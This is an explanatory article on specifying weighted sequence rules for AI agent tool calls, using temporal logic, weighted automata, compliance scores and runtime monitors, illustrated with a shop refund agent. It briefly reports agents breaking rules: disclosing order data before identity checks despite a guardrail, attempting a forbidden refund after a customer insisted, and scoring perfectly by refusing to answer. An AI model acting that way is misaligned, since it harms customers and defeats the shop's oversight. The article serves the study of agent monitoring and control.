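# Weighted rules on sequences of AI agent actions and tool calls

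## Agent runs as sequences, and rules about them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (a system trained to produce text) carries out a task by asking other software to take actions, such as opening a customer's order, paying a refund or sending an email. Organisations that deploy agents set rules for these actions. Some rules apply to one action at a time, such as a limit on the size of a refund. Others apply to the whole sequence, such as a requirement that the agent check a customer's identity before paying out any money. An agent can break a sequence rule even if each action would be fine on its own. A weighted rule also has a number for how much a breach counts. Developers can use these numbers to compare two runs that both break rules, or to let an agent accept a small breach to avoid a large one.

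### The agent loop and the trace

The language model in an agent only produces text. In the definition from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the model receives the conversation so far at each step and returns either a reply in words or a tool call. A tool call names one outside function and supplies its arguments. For example, it might name the refund tool and supply an order number and an amount.

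The runtime, an ordinary program around the model, does the rest. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the cycle in formal steps. The runtime sends the prompt to the model and collects the output. It searches the output for a tool call and adds a record of that call to the prompt. Then the tool runs, perhaps changing a row in the order database, and returns a result, which the runtime also adds to the prompt. The model runs again on the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

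A trace is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls and their results. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each step as the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the run. A sequence rule is one whose verdict depends on the trace rather than on a single call.

### A customer-service agent with five tools

For example, an agent might handle refund requests for a shop. It has five tools, and a call to each tool can be written as one letter: verify (v) checks the customer's identity, lookup (l) opens the order, refund (r) pays money back, log (g) writes an entry in the shop's records, and email (e) sends the customer a message. The letters leave out arguments and results, which is harmless as long as each run concerns one customer and one order. The shop has three rules.

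- Rule 1: no refund before verification. Weight 10.
- Rule 2: a log entry follows every lookup before the run ends. Weight 3.
- Rule 3: at most two emails. Weight 1 for each extra one.

The run v l r g, called Trace A, breaks no rules. Trace B, l r v g, breaks only Rule 1, because the agent issues the refund before verifying. The lookup before verification is allowed, since Rule 1 applies only to refunds. Trace C, v l r e e e e, breaks Rule 2 because no log entry follows the lookup, and Rule 3 because it has two emails too many. Trace D, v l r followed by ten emails, breaks the same two rules as C, but has eight emails too many.

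Traces A and B contain the same four calls, so a checker that receives one call at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, must pass both runs or stop both. Trace C breaks Rule 2 because a call is missing, which leaves the checker no call to stop. In trace D, no single email is wrong by itself, since the tenth differs from the first only in its place in the run.

American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes the same fault in payments. A transfer has four steps: verify identity, validate the account, approve the transaction, and execute the transfer. An agent that skips to the last step sends a request that may look valid by itself. Kamath and colleagues describe a case from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. A customer, Sofia Li, wanted to return a digital camera, and the shop's rules required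 the agent to confirm her identity before doing anything else. The agent immediately opened her order and disclosed its details. DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a second language model judges the agent's output against the written rules, was running at the time but didn't prevent the breach.

Checking the outcome doesn't help much either. After A and after B, the shop's database could look the same, with one verified customer, one refund and one log entry. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) criticize benchmarks that inspect only the final state, because such a check cannot establish whether the agent followed the right procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that completes the task with a breach along the way. Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs that answer a question about a code repository in identical words, one after searching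 and reading the files and the other without retrieving anything.

Timing faults are common but not the majority in the data from *LEANGUARD* (2026), which puts a guardrail of that name between agents and their tools. The guardrail stopped 411 calls for bad timing, mostly because the agent acted before authenticating the customer or before reading the record it was about to act on. Two other groups were larger, with 551 malformed or unavailable calls, which a checker can catch one at a time, and 572 failures of authorisation. But 338 of those 572 were changes that the customer had not confirmed, and confirmation also has to come earlier in the run, though in the chat and not in a tool call. The count of 411 also depends on how strict the rules are, because 164 of those calls broke only the two stricter ones.

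### Finite automata

Checking a sequence rule requires memory, but often very little. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states whose only memory is its current state. It reads a trace call by call, updating its state as it goes, and accepts or rejects the trace at the end.

The automaton for rule 1 needs three states: "unverified", where every run starts, "verified", and "breach". In "unverified", a v leads to "verified", an r leads to "breach", and any other call changes nothing. The automaton never leaves "verified" or "breach", and it accepts any trace that doesn't end in "breach". On trace B, it stays in "unverified" after the l and moves to "breach" on the r. The later v doesn't change the state, so the automaton rejects the trace. On trace A, the v comes before the r, so the automaton stays in "verified" when it reads the r and accepts the trace.

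The automaton for Rule 2 needs only two states, "nothing owed" and "log entry owed". A lookup moves it to the second state, a log entry moves it back to the first, and it accepts a run only if the run ends with nothing owed. Under this rule, a run can leave the non-accepting state and still be accepted. Halfway through trace A, just after the refund, a log entry is still owed, but the final g returns the automaton to "nothing owed".

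The automaton for Rule 3 has four states, for no emails, one, two, and more than two. It rejects both C and D because it uses the same state for every count above two. Distinguishing four emails from ten requires a weighted automaton, which has numbers on its transitions and returns a number instead of a yes or no.

### The operators of LTLf

Drawing states gets tedious once there are thirty rules. Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, is a notation for writing the same kind of rule as a formula. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) gave the definitions that most later work uses. A formula combines basic statements, such as "this call is a refund", using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and operators for time. Each operator has an exact meaning at a position i in the trace, and a trace satisfies a formula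 when the formula holds at the first position.

| Operator | Holds at position i when | Small rule |
|---|---|---|
| X φ, "next" | there is a position i+1 and φ holds there | X l: the second call is a lookup |
| F φ, "eventually" | φ holds at i or at some later position | F g: the run contains a log entry |
| G φ, "always" | φ holds at i and at every later position | G ¬e: the run contains no email |
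| φ U ψ, "until" | ψ holds at some position j, at i or later, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j | ¬r U v: a verification happens, and no refund comes before it |

Rule 2 is G(l → F g), which means that whenever a call is a lookup, a log entry comes later. One log entry can satisfy the rule for several lookups, so l l l g passes. If the shop wants a separate log entry for each lookup, in whatever order they come, the checker has to count without an upper limit, which no finite automaton can do.

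Rule 1 is (¬r U v) ∨ G ¬r, where the second part allows runs without refunds. It is needed because "until" requires the verification to happen, so ¬r U v alone would count a run as a breach if the agent looked up an order, logged it and stopped without issuing a refund. Rule 3, treated as a yes-or-no rule, is ¬F(e ∧ X F(e ∧ X F e)), which means that a run contains at most two emails.

Some formulas are also easy to misread because traces end. At the last position, X φ is false whatever φ is, because there is no next call. "The next call is not an email" (X ¬e) therefore differs from "it is not the case that the next call is an email" (¬X e), and only the second holds at the final call. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace, G F g, "always eventually a log entry", only requires the run to end with a log entry. Somebody who writes it may want the agent to log regularly throughout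 the run.

In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) translate any LTLf formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, so a developer can write the formula and have software build the automaton. Some automata have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, a two-state automaton can check that a run has an even number of calls, but no LTLf formula can express that rule, though developers probably don't need that particular one.

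Writing rules as formulas also lets software test whether a set of rules contradicts itself, by checking whether any trace satisfies all of them. This problem is PSPACE-complete in general, so all known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete for traces of bounded length. This is still hard in theory, but the bounded case is the relevant one for agents that run under a cap on calls, as in Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark, where the cap is between 20 and 60.

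Most systems for agents put a language that is easier to use on top. Kamath and colleagues give developers predicates such as Before and After, and Anand and colleagues use checks such as "call", "no call" and "precedes", with concrete arguments filled in. Arguments matter in practice. For example, Kamath and colleagues' version of the identity rule requires the verified customer to own the order, which the letters v and r alone cannot express.

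### Where the notation comes from

Rules about sequences of actions predate language models. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed reasoning about time as a way to prove programs correct. He reduced the common notions of correctness to two: invariance, where a property holds throughout the run, and eventuality, where one situation is always followed sooner or later by another, as when an operating system grants every request it receives. Rule 2 is an eventuality. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, turned from proof to enforcement. He used security automata, which follow a running program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. His first example forbids sending any message after the program has read a file. The automaton has two states, and the second has no transition for "send". Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst (2007), in *DECLARE*,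 applied temporal logic to office work. Their software let a manager specify a business procedure by drawing lines between activities, with a temporal formula hidden behind each line. In their hotel example, a bill must follow every room service, which has the same form as Rule 2.

### Hard rules and soft rules

DECLARE also let rules be mandatory or optional. The software enforced mandatory rules, but when a user was about to break an optional rule, it only gave a warning, and the user could go ahead anyway. The hotel's optional rule was to bill for additional cleaning. The receptionist decided whether to bill, since only some guests are to blame for the mess. Each optional rule had a level from 1 to 10 for how dangerous a breach would be, and the warning displayed that level.

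An agent often runs with no receptionist to read the warning, so more depends on the number. A hard rule is one that no gain elsewhere can justify breaking. A soft rule is one that the agent may break for a stated penalty, and its weight sets how much the breach counts. By this definition all three of the shop's rules are soft, including Rule 1. Its weight of 10 is high next to the others' 3 and 1, but a large enough gain could still outweigh it. If the shop considers paying an unverified stranger unacceptable whatever the circumstances, it needs a hard rule instead of a weight of 10.

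### Four places for a rule

A developer can put the same rule in four places. The simplest is the prompt, where the developer writes "verify the customer before any refund" and relies on the model to comply. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that some tools in τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench carry out any well-formed request, including requests that the written rules forbid, so compliance depends on the model applying every relevant rule before every change it makes. Kamath and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, attempted to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account after the customer insisted, even though the original payment was by credit card and the prompt contained the rule against this.

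The second place is a runtime monitor, a program outside the model that reads the trace as it grows and reports on the next call or intervenes. The guardrail that American Express describes compares each requested call with the steps already completed and with limits on repetition. If the agent requests the transfer before the approval, the guardrail rejects the call and returns the name of the missing step, which the agent can then complete. A runtime monitor suits Rules 1 and 3, but it suits Rule 2 less well because a missing log entry could still be added before the run ends.

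A rule can also go into the cost function of a planner, a program that compares whole sequences of actions before any are carried out and picks the one with the lowest cost. Weights fit naturally here because each violation adds to a sequence's total cost. De Giacomo and Vardi mention that planning researchers were already using temporal logic for preferences and soft constraints.

The last place to apply the rules is the training reward, the score that training pushes a model to increase. Developers let the model attempt many tasks, score each trace against the rules, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Elkoussy and Perez use a single specification to block calls during a run and to compute this reward, so both always follow the same rules.

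Training, however, gives the agent a learned policy, which is a mapping from what the agent receives to what it does, rather than the rule itself. That mapping may agree with Rule 1 on every training task even if nothing in it corresponds to "no refund before verification". It could instead amount to "call the tool named verify first when the conversation opens with a refund request". The rule and the policy can lead to different actions under distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained or was tested on and those it later meets. The customer might ask about delivery for twenty minutes before mentioning a refund, or the shop might rename its tools. Elkoussy and Perez include such differences in their tests, with 39 tasks whose workflow patterns they kept out of training and another 39 that pair familiar patterns with tool names the model never met in training.

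Renaming a tool can also break a monitor. If the shop renames `verify` and nobody updates the monitor, the monitor never registers a verification and blocks every refund, so somebody will soon complain. If the learned policy fails instead, the refund goes through and no tool returns an error.

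## Stating soft rules with weights

Before a shop can use a soft rule in a monitor, a planner or a training reward, somebody has to specify the penalty for each breach and how to combine several breaches. The weights 10, 3 and 1 are only part of that specification. They don't determine whether eight surplus emails count eight times or once, or whether enough surplus emails could be worse than a refund to a stranger. Existing notations differ on these points, and which of the shop's four traces ranks worst depends on the notation.

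### Weighted automata and semirings

Formally, a weighted automaton has a finite set of states, an alphabet (for the shop, v, l, r, g and e) and a set of transitions. Each transition leads from one state to another on one letter and has a weight. Each state has a final weight, which applies when the trace ends there.

A path is a sequence of transitions that reads the whole trace. In a deterministic automaton each trace has exactly one path. In a nondeterministic one, two transitions can leave the same state on the same letter, so a trace can have many paths. Getting a single value out of all these weights therefore takes two operations, one for the weights along a path and one for the results of different paths. Droste and Gastin (2019), in *Aperiodic Weighted Automata and Weighted First-Order Logic*, take both from a semiring, which is a set of values with an "addition" ⊕ and a "multiplication"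 ⊗ that meet these conditions:

- ⊕ is associative and commutative, and has a neutral element, "zero".
- ⊗ is associative, and has a neutral element, "one".
- ⊗ distributes over ⊕, so a ⊗ (b ⊕ c) = (a ⊗ b) ⊕ (a ⊗ c), and likewise with a on the right.
- Multiplying any value by "zero" gives "zero".

The value of a path is the ⊗-product of its weights, and the value of a trace is the ⊕-sum of the values of its successful paths.

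For penalties, the usual choice is the min-plus semiring, in which, confusingly, ⊗ is ordinary addition and ⊕ is the minimum. The values are 0, 1, 2 and so on, together with ∞. Penalties add up along a path, and the path with the lowest total counts. "Zero" is ∞, since min(a, ∞) = a, and "one" is the number 0, since a + 0 = a. The distributive law becomes a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c), which holds because adding the same penalty to two options doesn't change which is lower. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the length of the trace, but because of this law, a program can read the trace once and keep only the lowest total so far for each state.

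The same automaton gives different information under different semirings. Balakrishnan, Atasever and Deshmukh (2024), in *Motion Planning for Automata-based Objectives using Efficient Gradient-based Methods*, have a robot that must visit a red, a green and an orange region in that order and stay out of a blue one. Transitions into the failure state weigh 0 and all others weigh 1. With "or" for ⊕ and "and" for ⊗, the result is 1 if the robot never failed and 0 if it did. With min-plus, the same weights add up to the number of steps before the failure. (Their definition of min-plus swaps the two neutral elements, apparently by misprint, since a minimum that started from 0 would always be 0.)

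### The shop's three automata and their product

The shop needs one small automaton per rule. All weights are 0 except those in the last column.

| Rule | States | Changes of state | Weights above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unverified; verified | v leads to "verified" | 10 for each r in "unverified" |
| 2 | nothing owed; log entry owed | l leads to "log entry owed", g to "nothing owed" | final weight 3 in "log entry owed" |
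| 3 | no emails; one; two or more | each e leads to the next state, up to "two or more" | 1 for each e in "two or more" |

The automaton for Rule 1 no longer needs the "breach" state of its yes-or-no version, because the weight of 10 records the breach. The 3 for Rule 2 has to be a final weight instead of a transition weight, because a log entry could still follow until the run ends. Droste and Gastin's definition has weights only on transitions, so to use it the shop would add an end-of-trace letter to the alphabet and put the 3 on the transition that reads it.

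A program can combine the three automata into their product to get one total weight for all the rules. Each state of the product is a triple, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. Every trace starts in (unverified, nothing owed, no emails). Each letter moves all three parts at once, and the weight of that step is the sum of the three automata's weights.

| Trace | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
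| A: v l r g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: l r v g | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C: v l r and four emails | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D: v l r and ten emails | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |

In trace C, for example, the first five letters each have weight 0, because the customer is verified and the first two emails carry no penalty. The remaining two emails have weight 1 each, and the trace ends in the state (verified, log entry owed, two or more), whose final weight is 3.

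Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2010), in *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages*, study functions that assign a number to every trace. They show that if two automata each sum their weights along finite traces, a third automaton of the same kind computes the total of both, so the product construction works for any list of such rules. But the product gets large quickly, and thirty rules with two states each give it about a billion states. A program that only needs the total weight should therefore run the thirty small automata side by side and add the results.

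The violations in trace D have a higher total weight than those in trace B, so under these weights a missing log entry and eight surplus emails are worse than a refund to someone the agent hadn't verified. The shop may well disagree. It could raise the weight of Rule 1, but if runs have no maximum length, enough surplus emails will outweigh any finite value it chooses.

Another option is to assign weight ∞ to a refund issued before verification, which makes Rule 1 a hard rule. Trace B then has a total weight of ∞, whatever its other actions are. The drawback is that a run with one unverified refund has the same total weight as a run with five.

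Chatterjee and colleagues also consider automata that return the largest weight instead of the sum. They compare this with electricity, where energy use is a sum over time and peak power is a maximum. With the maximum, trace B has a value of 10, and traces C and D both have a value of 3. The unverified refund therefore ranks last, but once a log entry is missing, surplus emails add nothing to the value.

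Balakrishnan and colleagues compute the value of a trace by multiplying matrices, with one matrix per letter. The entry in row i and column j is the weight of the transition from state i to state j, or ∞ if there is none. For Rule 2, with the states in the order "nothing owed", "log entry owed", the calculation starts with the vector (0, ∞). A lookup changes this to (∞, 0), so the automaton can now only be in "log entry owed", with a total weight of 0 so far. If the trace ends there, the program adds the final weights (0, 3) entry by entry and takes the minimum, which is min(∞ + 0, 0 + 3) = 3. For the robot, using matrices lets standard optimization software work out how a small change in each movement would change the trace's value.

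### Several paths, and weighted logic

All three of the shop's automata are deterministic, so the minimum is taken over a single path. It would be taken over several paths if the shop wanted to add a penalty of 3 for every lookup without a later log entry. Rule 2 adds 3 only once, even if five lookups go unlogged.

No deterministic automaton can do this. After n lookups in a row, the trace's total weight must be 3n if it ends there, and 0 if a single log entry follows. If the running total grows with n, the log entry's fixed weight would have to cancel an unlimited amount. If the running total stays bounded, the fixed weight added when the trace ends would have to supply an unlimited amount.

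A nondeterministic automaton does this with two states, "a log entry is still to come" and "no more log entries", and may start in either. In "a log entry is still to come", lookups add nothing to the total, and on a g the automaton may stay or move to the other state. In "no more log entries", each lookup adds 3 and there is no transition for g. A trace may end only in "no more log entries". Each path in effect picks which log entry is the last, and a path that picks wrongly fails, so exactly one path succeeds. Droste and Gastin call such automata unambiguous. A program that reads the trace doesn't have to pick, because it can keep one running total for each state.

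The same rule is easier to read as a formula. In Droste and Gastin's weighted first-order logic, it is "for every position x, if x is a lookup and no log entry comes after x, then 3, otherwise 0". The logic combines the values for all positions with ⊗, which is addition in min-plus. Rule 3 becomes "for every position x, if x is an email and at least two emails come before it, then 1, otherwise 0". Droste and Gastin prove that formulas of this kind, which combine positions with ⊗ and never use ⊕, define the same functions as aperiodic unambiguous weighted automata. Aperiodic automata can't count in cycles, which excludes rules such as "an even number of calls". Software can convert a formula into an automaton, though the automaton may be exponentially larger.

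Developers mostly write rules in temporal logic rather than first-order logic, but the theory of weighted temporal logic is less complete. Droste and Gastin called it an open challenge to find a weighted linear temporal logic that is expressive enough and works for general semirings. A common workaround is to keep LTLf unchanged and attach a number to each whole formula.

### The compliance score

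AgentLTL does this. In Elkoussy and Perez's definition, a procedure is a list of formulas with positive weights, and a finished trace either satisfies or violates each one. The compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules),

which lies between 0 and 1. The shop's weights total 14. Trace A scores 1 and trace B scores 1 − 10/14, or 0.29. Traces C and D both violate Rules 2 and 3, so both score 1 − 4/14, or 0.71.

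Trace D is the worst of the four by summed cost but far better than B by compliance score, which counts a broken rule only once, however often the agent breaks it. After the third email, sending a hundred more therefore doesn't worsen the compliance score.

The shop can make the score depend on the number of emails again by writing more rules. Suppose it replaces Rule 3 with eight rules of weight 1 each, which allow at most two emails, at most three, and so on up to at most nine. Trace C breaks two of them and trace D breaks all eight. The total weight is now 21, and the scores are 1 for A, 0.52 for B, 0.76 for C and 0.48 for D, so D is the worst again. Emails after the tenth don't lower the score further, because no rule sets a limit above nine.

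Trace B's score rose from 0.29 to 0.52 in the process, although neither the trace nor Rule 1 changed. The score is a fraction of the total weight, so adding a rule that a run satisfies reduces the effect of its breaches on the score. A pass mark such as 0.7 therefore means little without the list of rules, and scores from different rule sets aren't comparable.

An agent that makes no calls also gets a perfect score in the shop example, because all three rules hold on an empty trace. Elkoussy and Perez ran into a version of this problem with a rule that every file or function named in an answer must appear in some tool result. An agent that refuses to answer names nothing, so it satisfies the rule. Rules that require certain calls prevent this, and AgentLTL's benchmark includes such rules.

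### AgentLTL's six layers

Elkoussy and Perez sort the rules for their benchmark into six layers, and every rule in a layer has the same weight.

| Layer | What a rule in the layer checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The agent took the right branch and not the forbidden one | 2.0 |
| L2 | Arguments that come straight from the prompt are correct | 1.5 |
| L3 | The whole sequence of required calls occurs in order | 4.0 |
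| L4 | One particular call comes before another | 3.0 |
| L5 | The agent called a tool the required number of times, or never | 3.0 |
| L6 | All arguments are exact, including values computed along the way | 1.0 |

L6 has a low weight because the tools do arithmetic and the result of one call is often an argument of the next. If the agent makes one mistake early on, every later argument is wrong too, even if it calls all the right tools in the right order. With equal weights, that single mistake could bring the score close to zero. Elkoussy and Perez wanted arithmetic mistakes and procedural mistakes to show up separately, so they put about 73% of the total weight on L3, L4 and L5.

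The weights in the table apply to single rules, and a task can have many rules in one layer, so a layer's influence depends on its weight times its number of rules. In one example task, the weights add up to 46.5. L3 has a higher weight per rule than L4, but L4 has a rule for each pair of calls and accounts for 55% to 77% of the lost weight across the seven models tested. L3 and L4 also overlap. If two calls are in the wrong order and an L4 rule covers that pair, the agent loses 4.0 under L3 and 3.0 under L4 for the same mistake.

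Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed about 95% or more of the checks in L1, L2, L5 and L6, but only 15% in L3 and 31% in L4. Its compliance score was 0.735, and 94% of its answers were correct. Someone who cared less about order would have given the same traces a much higher score, which may be a fair reason to prefer the layer-by-layer figures to the single number.

### Priority orders

Some people who write rules want a strict order instead of trade-offs. If Rule 1 comes first, breaking it is worse than any number of breaches of lesser rules.

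Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, add two connectives to LTLf for this purpose. Ordered disjunction means "φ, or failing that ψ". Prioritized conjunction, φ & ψ, asks for both but treats φ as more important. Each formula has a number of options, which is 1 for a plain LTLf formula. Ordered disjunction adds the options of its two parts, and prioritized conjunction multiplies them. A trace satisfies a formula to some degree, with 1 the best. If it satisfies φ to degree i and ψ to degree j, its degree for φ & ψ is

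(options of ψ) × (i − 1) + j.

One step down on φ therefore always costs more than the largest possible drop on ψ.

The shop could write "Rule 1, or failing that anything", do the same for Rules 2 and 3, and join the three in that order. The resulting formula has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options. Trace A has degree 1, traces C and D have degree 4, and trace B has degree 5. Without the words "or failing that anything", any trace that broke a rule would fail the whole formula. The method gives all failing traces the same worst score, so B, C and D would tie.

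These degrees are also sums of weights. A trace's degree is 1, plus 4 if it breaks Rule 1, plus 2 if it breaks Rule 2 and plus 1 if it breaks Rule 3. For rules that count once, strict priority only requires each weight to be larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. The shop's weights of 10, 3 and 1 meet this condition, so the compliance score also puts trace B last. Li and colleagues translate their formulas into weighted deterministic automata whose weights add up to exactly the degree.

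Averaging doesn't preserve strict priority, however. Li and colleagues divide the degree by the number of options plus one to get a dissatisfaction score between 0 and 1. When outcomes are uncertain, they look for behaviour that minimizes the expected score. Suppose one plan is certain to break Rule 3 and nothing else, for an expected degree of 2. Another plan goes perfectly 80% of the time and breaks Rule 1 the other 20%, for an expected degree of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. Minimizing the expected score selects the second plan, which risks an unverified refund to avoid sending one extra email.

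Degrees also treat C and D alike. To count repeated breaches and keep strict priority, the shop can use pairs of numbers, with the penalty for Rule 1 first and the penalty for the other rules second. Traces A to D then get (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 11). Comparing the first numbers, and using the second only to break ties, ranks the traces A, C, D, B from best to worst. *A Compositional Framework for Preference-Aware Agents* (Kappé, Arbab and Talcott, 2016) shows when such pairs form a semiring. Differences in the first number must never disappear as penalties accumulate.

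Sums of finite values meet this requirement, but the maximum doesn't. For example, suppose the first number is the size of the worst breach so far. A path at (1, 9) is better than one at (2, 0). If both then have a breach of size 5, they become (5, 9) and (5, 0), and the order reverses. A program that kept only the better path before that breach would have discarded the one that ends up better.

The same framework includes pairs without priority, for concerns that are equally important or can't be ranked until the system is running. In one example, the pair covers a patrolling robot's battery and its mission. With such a pair, one trace beats another only if it is at least as good on both numbers. Trace C still beats D, but B and D are incomparable, so somebody has to choose between them.

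If the shop limits the length of a run, ordinary weights are enough to give Rule 1 strict priority. With at most 60 calls, the penalties for lesser breaches add up to at most 60, from one unlogged lookup and 59 emails. A weight of 61 for Rule 1 therefore exceeds any possible total from the lesser breaches.

### Relaxation rules

Another approach is to keep the rules strict but allow particular deviations at a penalty. *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to collect data in two regions and upload it at one station, then collect data in a third region and upload it at another. If an obstacle blocks the way to the second station, a strict planner finds no acceptable route and the robot does nothing, although its owner would still like the data from the first two regions. In the paper's method,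 the user lists the permitted substitutions and omissions with a penalty for each, and the software finds the route with the lowest total penalty.

The shop could permit three deviations and give each a weight: 10 for leaving out a required verification, 3 for leaving out a required log entry, and 1 for sending an email beyond the limit. The weight of a trace is then the smallest total weight of deviations that account for it, and the four traces get 0, 10, 5 and 11 as before. The results differ if the agent pays two refunds before verifying. One missing verification accounts for both refunds, so the weight is 10, whereas the automaton for Rule 1 adds 10 for each refund and returns 20. The shop will prefer 10 if it sees the skipped check as the offence, or 20 if it worries about the money.

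Relaxation rules can also state that one action is an acceptable substitute for another, which a plain list of weighted rules handles badly. They apply to groups of actions as well as single ones. For instance, a user can allow the robot to replace one time unit in region P1 with two in region Q1, at a stated penalty. Kamale and colleagues show that several earlier methods, which edit one symbol at a time or separate hard from soft specifications, are special cases of this approach. Kamale and colleagues require that the rules need only finite memory to apply, because some of the questions are undecidable without that limit.

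Letting one action stand in for another can also change the penalties under other rules. Say the shop decides that an email may replace a log entry for a penalty of 1, perhaps because the logging tool is often down. In trace D, one of the ten emails now counts as the log entry, which adds 1, and seven of the other nine are surplus, which adds 7. The total penalty for D falls from 11 to 8, below the 10 for trace B. The shop wanted to be lenient about logging, but it has also made an unverified refund count as worse than a flood of emails.

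### Soft component automata

A large system often has several parts, each with its own preferences, and different teams may have written them. *A Component-oriented Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Kappé, Arbab and Talcott, 2017) describes each part as a soft component automaton. Every transition in the automaton has an action and a preference, and transitions whose preference falls below the automaton's threshold are unavailable. The agent takes the available transition it prefers most, and if that action turns out to be impossible, it can try the next one.

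One example is a drone that inspects crops. Its energy component has five states, one for each charge level from zero to four units. It ranks charging above spending one unit, and spending one unit above spending two. Other components handle the route, the camera and the avoidance of birds of prey. Combining components combines both their actions and their preferences. "Take a picture" and "move north" can merge into one action, while "move north" and "move south" can't. Even when the energy component ranks charging highest, the drone can still fly away if a hawk is coming.

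Preferences here belong to single steps, so the threshold applies to each step, not to a running total. If the shop wrote its rules this way with a threshold of 5, a refund before verification, with a weight of 10, would be unavailable. Surplus emails, with a weight of 1 each, would always be available, however many had already been sent. The definition also has no final weights, so it can't penalize a log entry that is missing at the end. The nearest equivalent is to make logging the preferred action whenever a log entry is still required.

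Combining preferences can also weaken a rule without anybody changing it. Suppose a security team's component assigns a penalty of 10 to refunding an unverified customer and 0 to verifying the customer first. A second team, in charge of waiting times, assigns 0 to the refund and 12 to verification. If the penalties are added, the refund totals 10 and verification 12, so the agent chooses the lower total and refunds the customer before verifying them. In Kappé and colleagues' earlier framework, the best compromise between combined soft constraints need not be the best choice for any one of them. This can't happen with yes-or-no constraints, because a solution to the combination has to satisfy every part. The later framework includes a method for tracing unwanted behaviour back to the components that allowed it.

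### Are the weights arbitrary?

Someone still has to choose the weights, since Elkoussy and Perez write that their formalism doesn't determine them, and that the choice strongly affects the score. In the shop, trace D is worse than trace B if Rule 1 has a weight of 10, and better if it has a weight of 12. It is hard to imagine an argument for choosing 10 over 12. The danger levels in DECLARE mattered less, because a person read them and made the decision. When a program adds up the weights, a weight of 10 means that the shop treats one unverified refund as exactly as bad as ten surplus emails.

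People can often compare two traces even if they can't put a number on either, and each comparison limits the weights. If the manager says that B is worse than D, then w₁ > w₂ + 8w₃, where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights of the three rules. If she also says that a missing log entry is worse than two surplus emails, then w₂ > 2w₃. The weights 12, 3 and 1 satisfy both conditions, but 10, 3 and 1 fail the first. Any weights that satisfy both conditions agree with both of her comparisons, so the exact numbers matter less than they seem to.

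The size of the weights, and not just their order, matters again once the agent weighs breaches against something else, such as the value of finishing the task. Some judgments don't fit any set of weights for these three rules. A manager might consider a third email harmless and a tenth one harassment. The automaton for Rule 3 adds the same weight for both, and it would need more states to add more for later emails.

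The weights can also be learned from examples. *WFA-IRL* (Wang and Atanasov, 2021) fits a weighted automaton to traces that an expert has demonstrated and scored. The method builds a table with a row for each beginning of a trace and a column for each ending, and fills each cell with the score of the combined trace. In the shop example, the cell in row "v l" and column "r g" would hold the score of trace A. If two beginnings leave the automaton in the same state, their rows are identical, so an automaton with few states produces a table with few independent rows. The method approximates the table with a low-rank one and computes the automaton's weights from that. A separate step learns a cost for each move by adjusting the costs until a planner's choices resemble the expert's.

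In small grid worlds where an agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, the learned automata distinguished successful sequences from unsuccessful ones, and the behaviour carried over to new layouts. These tasks are quite different from customer service. The method also still requires judgment, since the expert has to score the demonstrations and somebody has to set the score that counts as success. The learned automaton uses ordinary multiplication and addition of real numbers, so none of its weights is the penalty for a missing log entry, and a manager would have trouble finding out why a run scored badly.

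The easiest check is to change the weights and see whether the ranking changes. In four of the six pairs of the shop's traces (A against each of the others, and C against D), the order is the same for all positive weights. Trace B stays worse than C unless the weight of Rule 1 falls below 5, half its present value. Only the order of B and D is sensitive to modest changes in the weights. It flips if the weight of Rule 1 rises above 11 or the weight of an email drops below 0.875. So the objection is right about one pair out of six, and that is the pair to ask the manager about. Elkoussy and Perez say that changing AgentLTL's weights would mainly affect the penalties for wrong values, since breaches of order and count dominate the score. But they say this in an appendix and do not report testing it, and the large share of L4 suggests that its weight, at least, would make a difference.

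Thresholds need the same check. Chatterjee and colleagues call a threshold isolated if no trace has a value close to it. They prove that, for infinite traces with average or discounted costs, small changes to the weights don't move any trace across an isolated threshold. Suppose the shop sends every run that costs 10 or more to a human reviewer. Trace B costs exactly 10, so the slightest cut to the weight of Rule 1 would let it through. If the threshold is 9.5 instead, no trace is close to it, because all costs are whole numbers, and every positive weight can change by just under 5% without moving any run across. That is still a narrow margin for weights that somebody chose by feel.

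## What a runtime monitor can decide and enforce

The automaton for Rule 1 adds 10 when the agent pays a refund before verifying the customer, but it doesn't stop the refund. The shop needs a runtime monitor to do that. The same automaton can also supply a planner's costs or a training reward. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that compiles each rule into one automaton, which blocks calls during a session and scores the recorded trace afterwards.

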